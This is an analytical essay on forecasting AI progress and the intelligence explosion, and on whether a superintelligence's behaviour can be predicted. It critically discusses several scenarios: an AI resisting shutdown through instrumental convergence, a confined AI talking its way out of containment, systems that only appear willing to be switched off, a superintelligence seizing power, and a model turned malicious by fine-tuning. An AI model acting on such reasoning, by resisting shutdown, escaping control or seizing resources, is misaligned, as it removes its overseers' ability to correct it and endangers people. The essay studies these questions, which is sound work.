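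Other predictions count as true only if they are read generously. Kurzweil had written that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages, and he defended this by citing apps that had appeared at the end of 2009. He had also written that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insisted that they were, though a market survey expected them to make up only about 6 per cent of non-memory chips by 2015. A score depends heavily on what counts as "common", how late is too late, and whether a sentence that is half true and half false counts as right. It also gives as much credit for predicting that laptops will get lighter as for predicting when a machine will beat the world chess champion.

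Kurzweil did make some predictions of the harder kind. In 1990 he wrote that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 1999 he correctly predicted that drones would be commonplace in war by 2009. By his account, critics expected the Human Genome Project to take thousands of years, based on the speed of the machines at its start. It finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Assuming steady exponential improvement would have produced a much better forecast than the critics'.

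The forecasts that have come due since then have had mixed results. Kurzweil said in 2001 that computers would read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century. Language models arrived a little late for that, but he was closer than most people at the time. Supercomputers now reach 10¹⁸ calculations per second, far above his figure for the brain. But Becker puts ordinary personal computers at not much more than 10¹² calculations per second, while Kurzweil had expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ or so by now. The two figures differ slightly in what they count, because Kurzweil assumed simple neural-network operations, which he estimated were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Even allowing for that, personal computers fall short by a factor of about 100, though a good graphics card would close part of the gap.

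Kurzweil's forecasts outside computing have been the least accurate. He expected devices in the 2020s that could assemble almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nobody has built one. He also expected the resolution of brain scans taken from outside the skull to double every year, and in 2006 he had offered to give a reliable figure for three quantities, including this one. Becker reports that the best resolution in 2024 was not appreciably better than in 2000. By Kurzweil's own account, safety concerns have delayed connecting brains to computers, and his dates for longer life have also slipped. Faster computers help with all of these problems, but they don't speed up experiments on living bodies and new materials.

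### Measured trends in AI

Since Kurzweil first drew his curves, researchers have begun to measure the abilities of AI systems directly, rather than inferring them from computing power. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, then estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every six to seven months over the whole series, which begins in 2019.

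The shorter doubling time means about seventeen-fold growth a year, and the longer one about three-and-a-half-fold. Over three years, task length would grow about 5,000-fold at the first rate and about 40-fold at the second. Both forecasts come from the same set of measurements and differ only in which years the forecaster chose to fit. Newer results don't yet show which forecast is more accurate. METR reported in May 2026 that the strongest model it had measured managed tasks of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current set of tasks.

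The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch puts the recent pace at about 14 points a year. The trend is impressively straight, but Epoch estimates that the best score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than it did before. A careful forecaster who extended the trend at the start of 2024 would therefore have underestimated progress, an error Kurzweil has long accused others of making.

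Experts with access to the same curves still disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of specialists in the spring of 2026. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, their median date was 2050, while a group of forecasters with strong track records said 2047. In July 2026, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the institute asked about a system better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Based on recent test results, the institute also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

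Kurzweil's date, 2029, is earlier than any of these. He has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor 20,000 dollars that a machine will pass as human by then.

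## Can an intelligence explosion be forecast?

Most of Kurzweil's data come from a century in which people designed the computers. If machines take over that work, a forecaster can't simply extend the old curves, because better machines would design their successors faster. Whether this would lead to an explosion or only a brief spurt depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Good's argument

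I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He concluded that it could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But machines could keep designing better machines without an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent more intelligent, the successor designs one 25 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. However long this continues, no machine will be more than about 2.4 times as intelligent as the first. Good needs a further premise about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come.

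In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing as evidence, arguing that the gap in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

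The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also thinks that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers noted that he could restate his thesis purely in terms of design ability, but Thorstad replies that Turing's machines had no obvious design ability. That reply is less convincing now that AI systems write much of the code for their successors, but one early observation is still weak evidence about the long run.

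### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a formula for the premise that Good left out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula follows almost automatically from these definitions, so it can't be used to forecast anything until someone specifies how both quantities change as intelligence grows.

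If a system does its own design work, its optimization power plausibly rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is faster than any exponential. Bostrom worked out an example of this last case, assuming that outside researchers keep up a constant effort and that the system starts by contributing as much as they do. Its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before the end of month 18, and then becomes infinite.

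One equation covers all these cases:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*ʳ.

If optimization power grows as *I*ᵃ and recalcitrance as *I*ᵇ, then *r* = *a* − *b*. When *a* = 1, constant recalcitrance gives *r* = 1, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to *I* gives *r* = 0. In Bostrom's example, *r* approaches 2 as the system takes over most of the work. Much smaller differences in *r* also matter, as the equation's solutions with a starting *I* of 1 show.

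| Time | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

A forecaster with data only up to time 1 would see three nearly identical histories, but by time 10 an error of 0.1 in *r* changes the kind of future the forecast describes. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a future almost month by month, with AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to decide how much each generation of AI would speed up work on the next, and a timetable like theirs is very sensitive to that decision.

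To know *r*, someone would have to measure how much better a system gets at AI research when its intelligence rises by 1 per cent, and how much harder the next improvement then becomes. One measurement would not be enough, because *r* may change along the way. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence. If one researcher scores systems by *I* and another by the logarithm of *I*, the first may report exponential growth and the second linear growth in the same systems.

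The infinite entry in the table is a sign that the equation has stopped describing anything real, as with the population curve that reached infinity in November 2026. Machines run on a finite number of chips, and factories take years to build. If *r* is above 1, growth will keep speeding up until something outside the equation interferes, but the equation can't be used to predict how far growth will get before then.

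### Do improvements get harder?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Vinge's paper, explained where he thought the idea of an explosion came from. People imagine an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter, and they assume that the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Each round then takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before, so if the first takes a week, the whole infinite series takes 101 weeks.

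Hanson objected that the easiest improvements come first. If each round is 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and every round takes a week. If the difficulty rises faster, progress slows. He pointed out that schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and further years of study eventually add less. Computers had made chip engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder. He did expect some bursts of economic growth, for instance when people who had copied their minds onto computers made the first easy modifications.

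Thorstad also cites figures from drug and agricultural research. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A machine might be better at research than a person, but new discoveries would still become harder to find.

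Bostrom had appealed to history for the opposite view. He asked readers to suppose that systems double in capacity every 18 months while the effort behind them stays roughly constant, which he thought was about what Moore's law and better software had achieved. Because exponential growth adds more each year, constant effort would have to produce ever larger improvements, so recalcitrance would be falling as 1/*I*. Thorstad points out that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and that a chip's capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would conclude that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. With these corrections, the same history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

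Bostrom also listed ways a system might improve quickly, including faster hardware, more text to learn from and a single clever programming insight. Thorstad accepts that hardware and data would help, but finds no reason in the book to think they would keep helping over many rounds of improvement. He thinks the appeal to a single insight only restates the hope of an explosion.

Defenders of the forecast can accept that ideas get harder to find. Unlike a new drug, a better AI system can help researchers develop the next one, and people can run many copies of it. Optimization power might therefore rise fast enough to outweigh the difficulty. Thorstad himself notes that some models that predict an explosion already include falling research productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two feedback loops. In the first, existing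 knowledge helps people make further discoveries, but in industries from farming to semiconductors this effect is too weak to make growth speed up by itself. AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable systems, which then find further algorithms. Historical figures from farming can't show how strong this second loop is.

Thorstad next objects that one bottleneck is enough to hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This is a good argument against forecasts of a takeoff within days. But ten times the present pace would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which many people who expect an explosion would count as one. Developers can also use their growing revenue to buy more chips and data, so some bottlenecks may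 ease as AI improves.

His claim about physical limits is well supported, because transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and engineers struggle to keep dense circuits cool. But those limits may be far above human intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design.

Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion deserves little credence until its defenders produce much stronger evidence, since sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary. This seems right as a reply to anyone who confidently predicts an explosion. His evidence less clearly supports an equally confident prediction that no explosion will happen, because most of it comes from fields whose products don't do research.

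There is some early evidence on how AI systems perform once the easy improvements have been made. Several prominent researchers say that autonomous AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit, and *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models an agent as a robot that helps to pick apples. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. As The Decoder reports, contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated very roughly that each further 1 per cent cost 2,500 dollars' worth of human work. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimized version and a budget of up to 10,000 dollars, and they made only small gains. That fits Hanson's objection, though human contributors had also found by then that most of their ideas didn't work.

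### Benthall on prediction and data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines the recalcitrance of reasoning itself, meaning how hard it is to improve. He argues that becoming more intelligent in any field partly means getting better at prediction in that field. Hacking requires predictions about computer networks, and manipulating people requires predictions about how they will respond. So a system that can't easily improve its predictions by modifying itself can't set off an intelligence explosion that way either.

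He represents a predicting system with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*).

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability the system gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. *P*(*D*|*H*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and *P*(*D*) is the overall probability of the data. Benthall finds only four ways for such a system to predict better. It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but by definition it has its prior before it learns anything, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one. Or it could get better data, which requires interacting with the world.

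Suppose a system has to estimate how often a slightly bent coin lands heads from 100 tosses. Its estimate will typically be wrong by about 5 percentage points, no matter how much computing it does. Halving that error would take another 300 tosses. Even more data may not help if the sample is biased.

Benthall concludes that a system trying to improve its predictions would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that how hard these are to get depends on its surroundings. If good data become harder to find as the system improves, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) rises with intelligence. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear. He says the argument is not decisive, but thinks people worried about AI should focus on who may collect and store data.

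Benthall is right that thinking can't replace observation, but a system could improve a great deal before it reached perfect calculation. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by one standard measure, the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers disagree about how much of such progress comes from learning more from the same data and how much from finding better data. Benthall's argument is stronger if most of it comes from better data.

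Computation alone can also produce some data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games, which was possible because the rules specify exactly what each move does. A Bayesian model like Benthall's leaves out such discoveries because it assumes a perfect reasoner already knows everything that follows from its information.

In AI research, the data come largely from experiments run on computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on such experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. This partly supports Benthall, because evidently the researchers couldn't work out the answers just by thinking. But it also makes the main constraint chips, which a system inside a data centre has access to. Benthall's limit is much more severe for a system that needs data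 on how a drug affects the human body.

### The feedback loop in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how AI affects their own research, nearly all of them self-reported. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly 600 dollars by late August.

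These figures measure how much code engineers produce and how much researchers use AI, not how much faster AI improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests don't show this either. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but this doesn't show how much the models speed up AI development.

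The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at the company, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If writing code took up half of the research process, a machine that wrote it instantly would only double the overall speed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic still considers a stall unlikely because progress has not visibly flattened so far, but this is weak evidence because progress that follows an S-curve also flattens late.

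Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback itself. They avoid the problem of units by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a system of given ability takes less computation to train. Their counterpart of *r* is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. If it is above 1, progress speeds up by itself. They rewrite this condition as a product of three factors:

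return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

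Nobody has measured that factor directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. That would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

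However, the conclusion is sensitive to the other inputs. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list include one by Anson Ho, who thinks that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If only that figure is changed, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would pass it. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose, and say that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

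An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, without improving as fast at tasks whose results take a long time or are hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, although Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system might discover methods that also work for other tasks.

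Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a very similar threshold from a model in which each improvement in AI makes research more productive after a delay. His "reproduction number" is the strength of this feedback divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. In his basic model, spending more money on research speeds up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress does not prove that a runaway process is under way. A runaway process may also begin too slowly for anyone to notice, and it can end when research becomes hard enough.

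Burtsev also finds limits on how fast an advantage can grow and on what a single company can know. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new model takes six months to develop, an advantage can grow by at most half every six months, however much research people fit into each cycle. Because laboratories learn from one another, the industry as a whole could cross the threshold while every company's own figures remained below it.

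For now, forecasters have to guess. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predictions, gave 8 per cent. Better estimates would require figures that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems to do the research.

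## Can we know what a superintelligence would do?

Popular books describe in some detail what comes after superhuman intelligence, although Vinge thought that an "opaque wall" hid it from view. He took the word "singularity" from physics as a metaphor. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity inside a black hole, the laws of science "and our ability to predict the future would break down". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) similarly calls its event a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge's reason was partly the speed of such a mind and partly its quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. People might be just as far from understanding what he called strong superhumanity, a mind better than ours as well as faster.

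The same paper contains a fairly confident prediction about superhuman minds. Some people hoped to lock such a machine up and use only its advice. Vinge asked them to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of some "helpful advice" that also set him free. Vinge predicted that the advice would work, though he had no idea what it would be.

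### The 1998 exchange

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea because conversations about it tended to wander. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and in September 1998 everyone argued for two weeks on a mailing list. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever equal humans, but this time they most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

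Bostrom, one of the critics, pointed out that people used "the singularity" for three separate claims: that progress will become extremely fast (verticality), that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can foresee what follows (unpredictability). Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later collected nine meanings of the term and found that the main ones fell into much the same three groups. Bostrom thought the first two claims could be true and the third false. He said unpredictability is a very strong claim because it means we can know nothing about the world after the singularity. If so, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't know what their efforts would lead to.

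His own predictions were that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several superintelligent agents competed, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economics. He also suggested what he called the track hypothesis, that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and enough power to make the world conform to them. The values that prevailed would fix an end state, the arrangement of matter that best satisfies them, and the world would then move towards it as if on a track. A forecaster would need only a short list of the values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence was built.

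Bostrom himself noted two limits. Someone who knew that the machine's goal was to maximize pleasure might still be unable to work out what a universe with the most pleasure in it would look like, or to imagine living there. A bigger weakness is that the hypothesis depends on the makers giving the machine the values they intended. In 1998 Bostrom allowed that a machine could end up with unintended values, but only through "a serious mistake". He also assumed that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values. Without these two assumptions, the future may still follow a fixed course, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

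Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish, which can't understand people. He thought goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have general languages and sciences of mind, so he thought they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a much more capable mind. He expected the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall. This is a good argument that people could follow an explanation of what a superintelligence had done, but a weaker one that they could foresee it, because a student can often follow a proof he would never have found.

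The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that forecasters could start by ruling out some of what a superintelligence might do. For example, however clever a machine is, it almost certainly can't send signals faster than light. Such exclusions are reliable, but they leave open nearly everything people want to know, such as whether the machine would harm them.

In his reply, Vinge restated his claim in what he called its mild form. Superhuman intelligence was plausible within years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman would perhaps be not much deeper than a person, and that the rest of the system would supply extraordinarily good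 intuition. He also said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Nine days later Hanson gave up on the discussion, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This milder claim is much easier to accept, and it doesn't rule out any of the forecasts in popular books, though it should make readers less confident in them. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends a similar position, that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we can't now conceive, so we can expect profound changes but can't say what they will be.

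### Instrumental convergence

By the time he wrote *Superintelligence*, Bostrom no longer assumed that a machine would have the values its makers intended. A forecaster who doesn't know the goal can't use the track hypothesis. Instrumental convergence was his way to predict something about the machine anyway. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). It goes roughly as follows:

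1. A superintelligence will choose its actions because they help to achieve its final goal.
2. Some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with nearly every final goal.
3. A superintelligence will be intelligent enough to notice this.
4. So, whatever its goal, it will probably pursue these means unless they cost more than they are worth.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes an example that shows why the idea is attractive. If people found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently from place to place. They could recognize good engineering without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

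The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and a simple calculation shows why many researchers believe it. Suppose a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best meets its goal, there is a 90 per cent chance that the machine must stay on to reach the best one. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In many simplified environments, an agent does best by keeping its options open for most of the goals it could have.

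However, the 90 per cent comes entirely from treating all goals as equally likely. In practice, developers train systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which might make a willingness to be switched off much more common than one in ten. It might also produce systems that only appear willing. The theorem can't show which of these happens, because it covers all possible goals, not just the ones that training tends to produce.

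In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) accepted the random goals for the sake of argument and used decision theory to work out what would follow. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. The tendency to favour having more choices later might still give a machine some reason to resist being switched off, since a machine that is off has no further choices.

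Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that keeping one's goal is a means to achieving it, which Gallow had accepted. They argue that an agent isn't irrational to give up its goal. For example, a machine might count blades of grass until noon and then drop this goal. It did what its goal required before noon and no longer had that goal afterward, so it never neglected the means to a goal it had. Bostrom could answer that at eleven o'clock the machine's goal still includes counting grass in the afternoon. If it can foresee the change and easily prevent it, doing so looks like a means to its present goal. The paper's argument seems more convincing for changes that a machine doesn't foresee, which may be common while people are still training it.

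Müller and Cannon (2022), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, question whether "intelligence" means the same thing throughout the case for danger. The argument that machines will outgrow human control relies on general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on a narrower sense, skill at finding means to a goal. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider a pointless goal, but being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give the machine a reason to change it. It might reflect on its strange goal and endorse it.

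Despite these objections, instrumental convergence seems plausible as a claim about what would be useful to a goal-directed machine, but it is a weaker guide to what a particular machine would do. Taking resources from people is useful only if the machine expects to get away with it, and a machine that doubted this might do better by trading with them. The argument also applies only to systems that pursue goals fairly consistently over time, and it is an open question how far any given AI system does this.

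### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agrees with Vinge. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take, even when we know its final goals. He gives a short proof by contradiction that a superintelligence must be unpredictable in this sense.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
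2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The step from the first line to the second is mostly sound. If you know which move a grandmaster would make in every position, you can play those moves yourself. But if you get the moves by running a copy of the grandmaster's mind on a computer, you can play as well as a grandmaster without being any good at chess. So the third line holds only if people predict without help. A person with help from a second superintelligence might be able to predict what the first would do.

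The third line also requires the person to match *all* of the machine's decisions. A child who has learned noughts and crosses can predict every move of a perfect player without being a superintelligence. Even in chess, a player in check sometimes has only one legal move, which anyone who knows the rules can predict. The proof therefore shows that a person must get some decisions wrong, but not how many or how important they are.

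Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance, and he thinks all sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on the same instrumental goals. He concludes that AI can never be completely safe, though people can make it safer. His proof partly supports this, since nobody can check in advance every step of a plan they could not have thought of. But it doesn't show that any of the unforeseen steps would be harmful.

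### Moves and outcomes

Chess also shows that people can predict a system's goal without predicting its actions, which the proof leaves open. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't tell which move it would make on each turn, but as Yampolskiy notes, they could predict that it would try to win.

The rating system used in chess makes the point more precise. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, and a draw counts as half a win, that player's expected score per game is

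1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player gets worse at guessing the stronger player's moves, but a spectator becomes more certain of the result. Contributors to Arbital, a website on AI safety, called this combination of uncertainty about the moves and confidence in the result "Vingean uncertainty". Vinge's argument about the prisoner in the house had the same form.

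Yudkowsky and Soares base their 2025 book on the argument that the endpoint of a future with superintelligence is easier to predict than the path to it. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone, only that it would win. Bostrom similarly thinks the very long-term future in general may be relatively easy to predict, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*.

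Detailed stories about the path to an outcome deserve distrust because each uncertain step makes them less likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole story has only a 35 per cent chance of coming true. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, declined to tell such stories for this reason but still made claims about outcomes. An outcome can be much more likely than any one story if many routes lead to it. Three independent routes with a 35 per cent chance each would together give it about a 73 per cent chance. But if every route depends on the same doubtful premise, adding routes can't make the outcome more likely than that premise.

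Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a premise about the machine's goal. In chess everyone knows what counts as winning, so if we predict that Deep Blue will win, we also know roughly what the final position will look like. If nobody knows a superintelligence's goal, predicting that it will win means only that it will get what it wants. People would survive a win by a machine that wanted to leave for the outer solar system, but not a win by one that wanted to turn the Earth into computing equipment.

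Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training will produce goals its designers didn't intend, and that very few of the possible goals are best achieved by a world with flourishing people in it. This may be right, but it is a different argument from the one about chess, and it depends on how training shapes a system's goals and whether the system would want to use everything within reach. If the universe has plenty of other resources, a machine with a fairly small concern for people might spare them. It might not if what it cares about only resembles human welfare. We can't infer which is more likely from being sure that the machine would win.

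The world also has no fixed rules or starting position. A good amateur can beat the best chess program if it starts without its queen and both rooks. A superintelligence might likewise begin at a disadvantage, since people own the factories and power stations and can switch off its computers. This disadvantage depends on what happens before anyone notices a conflict. If people have already handed it the factories, it would start with the advantage.

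Luck also matters more outside chess. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round of a game has about an 84 per cent chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds, and a chance above 99.9 per cent over 1,001 rounds. Forecasting the winner from skill alone therefore works best in a long contest, or where the stronger side can recover from its failures. An attempt to seize power might be more like a single round, because people who saw it fail would try to prevent another attempt. But a machine could wait until its chances were much better than 55 per cent.

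*Superintelligence* relies on a great gap in ability, but that gap may be of limited value. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that errors in any forecast build up until the forecast is useless, which limits how intelligent any decision can be. In chess, by contrast, looking further ahead keeps helping because the rules never change.

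But open rules also allow moves that nobody has thought of, so they don't only favour people. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century general who knew every rule of siege warfare would not have expected aircraft. So a weaker form of the claim about the endpoint still holds. If a superintelligence were far more capable than everyone else, had enough time and wanted something that conflicted with human survival, betting against it would be unwise. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty depends on how likely those conditions are, which is a separate question.

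### Predicting current models

Developers already try to predict how a new AI model will behave before they release it, and they are best at predicting averages. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. For example, models had been getting worse at one test of reasoning as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

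Rare behaviour is a more serious problem for safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, a test with 1,000 requests has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. With a million requests a day, the model would give about ten such answers daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this risk from a small test. They measured how likely the model was to misbehave on each test request, and looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added requests. The rise was regular enough to extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more requests. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers, but people trying to misuse a model may not.

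Developers have also missed behaviour that was not rare. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company's tests had looked good, though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. Researchers who had been asked to guess the results beforehand found this outcome very surprising.

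That result is relevant to forecasts about superintelligence because it concerns how training shapes something like a goal. It gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to have effects that nobody intended. But the experts didn't foresee which way the model would change, which is a reason to be less confident in any particular outcome, including the one Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

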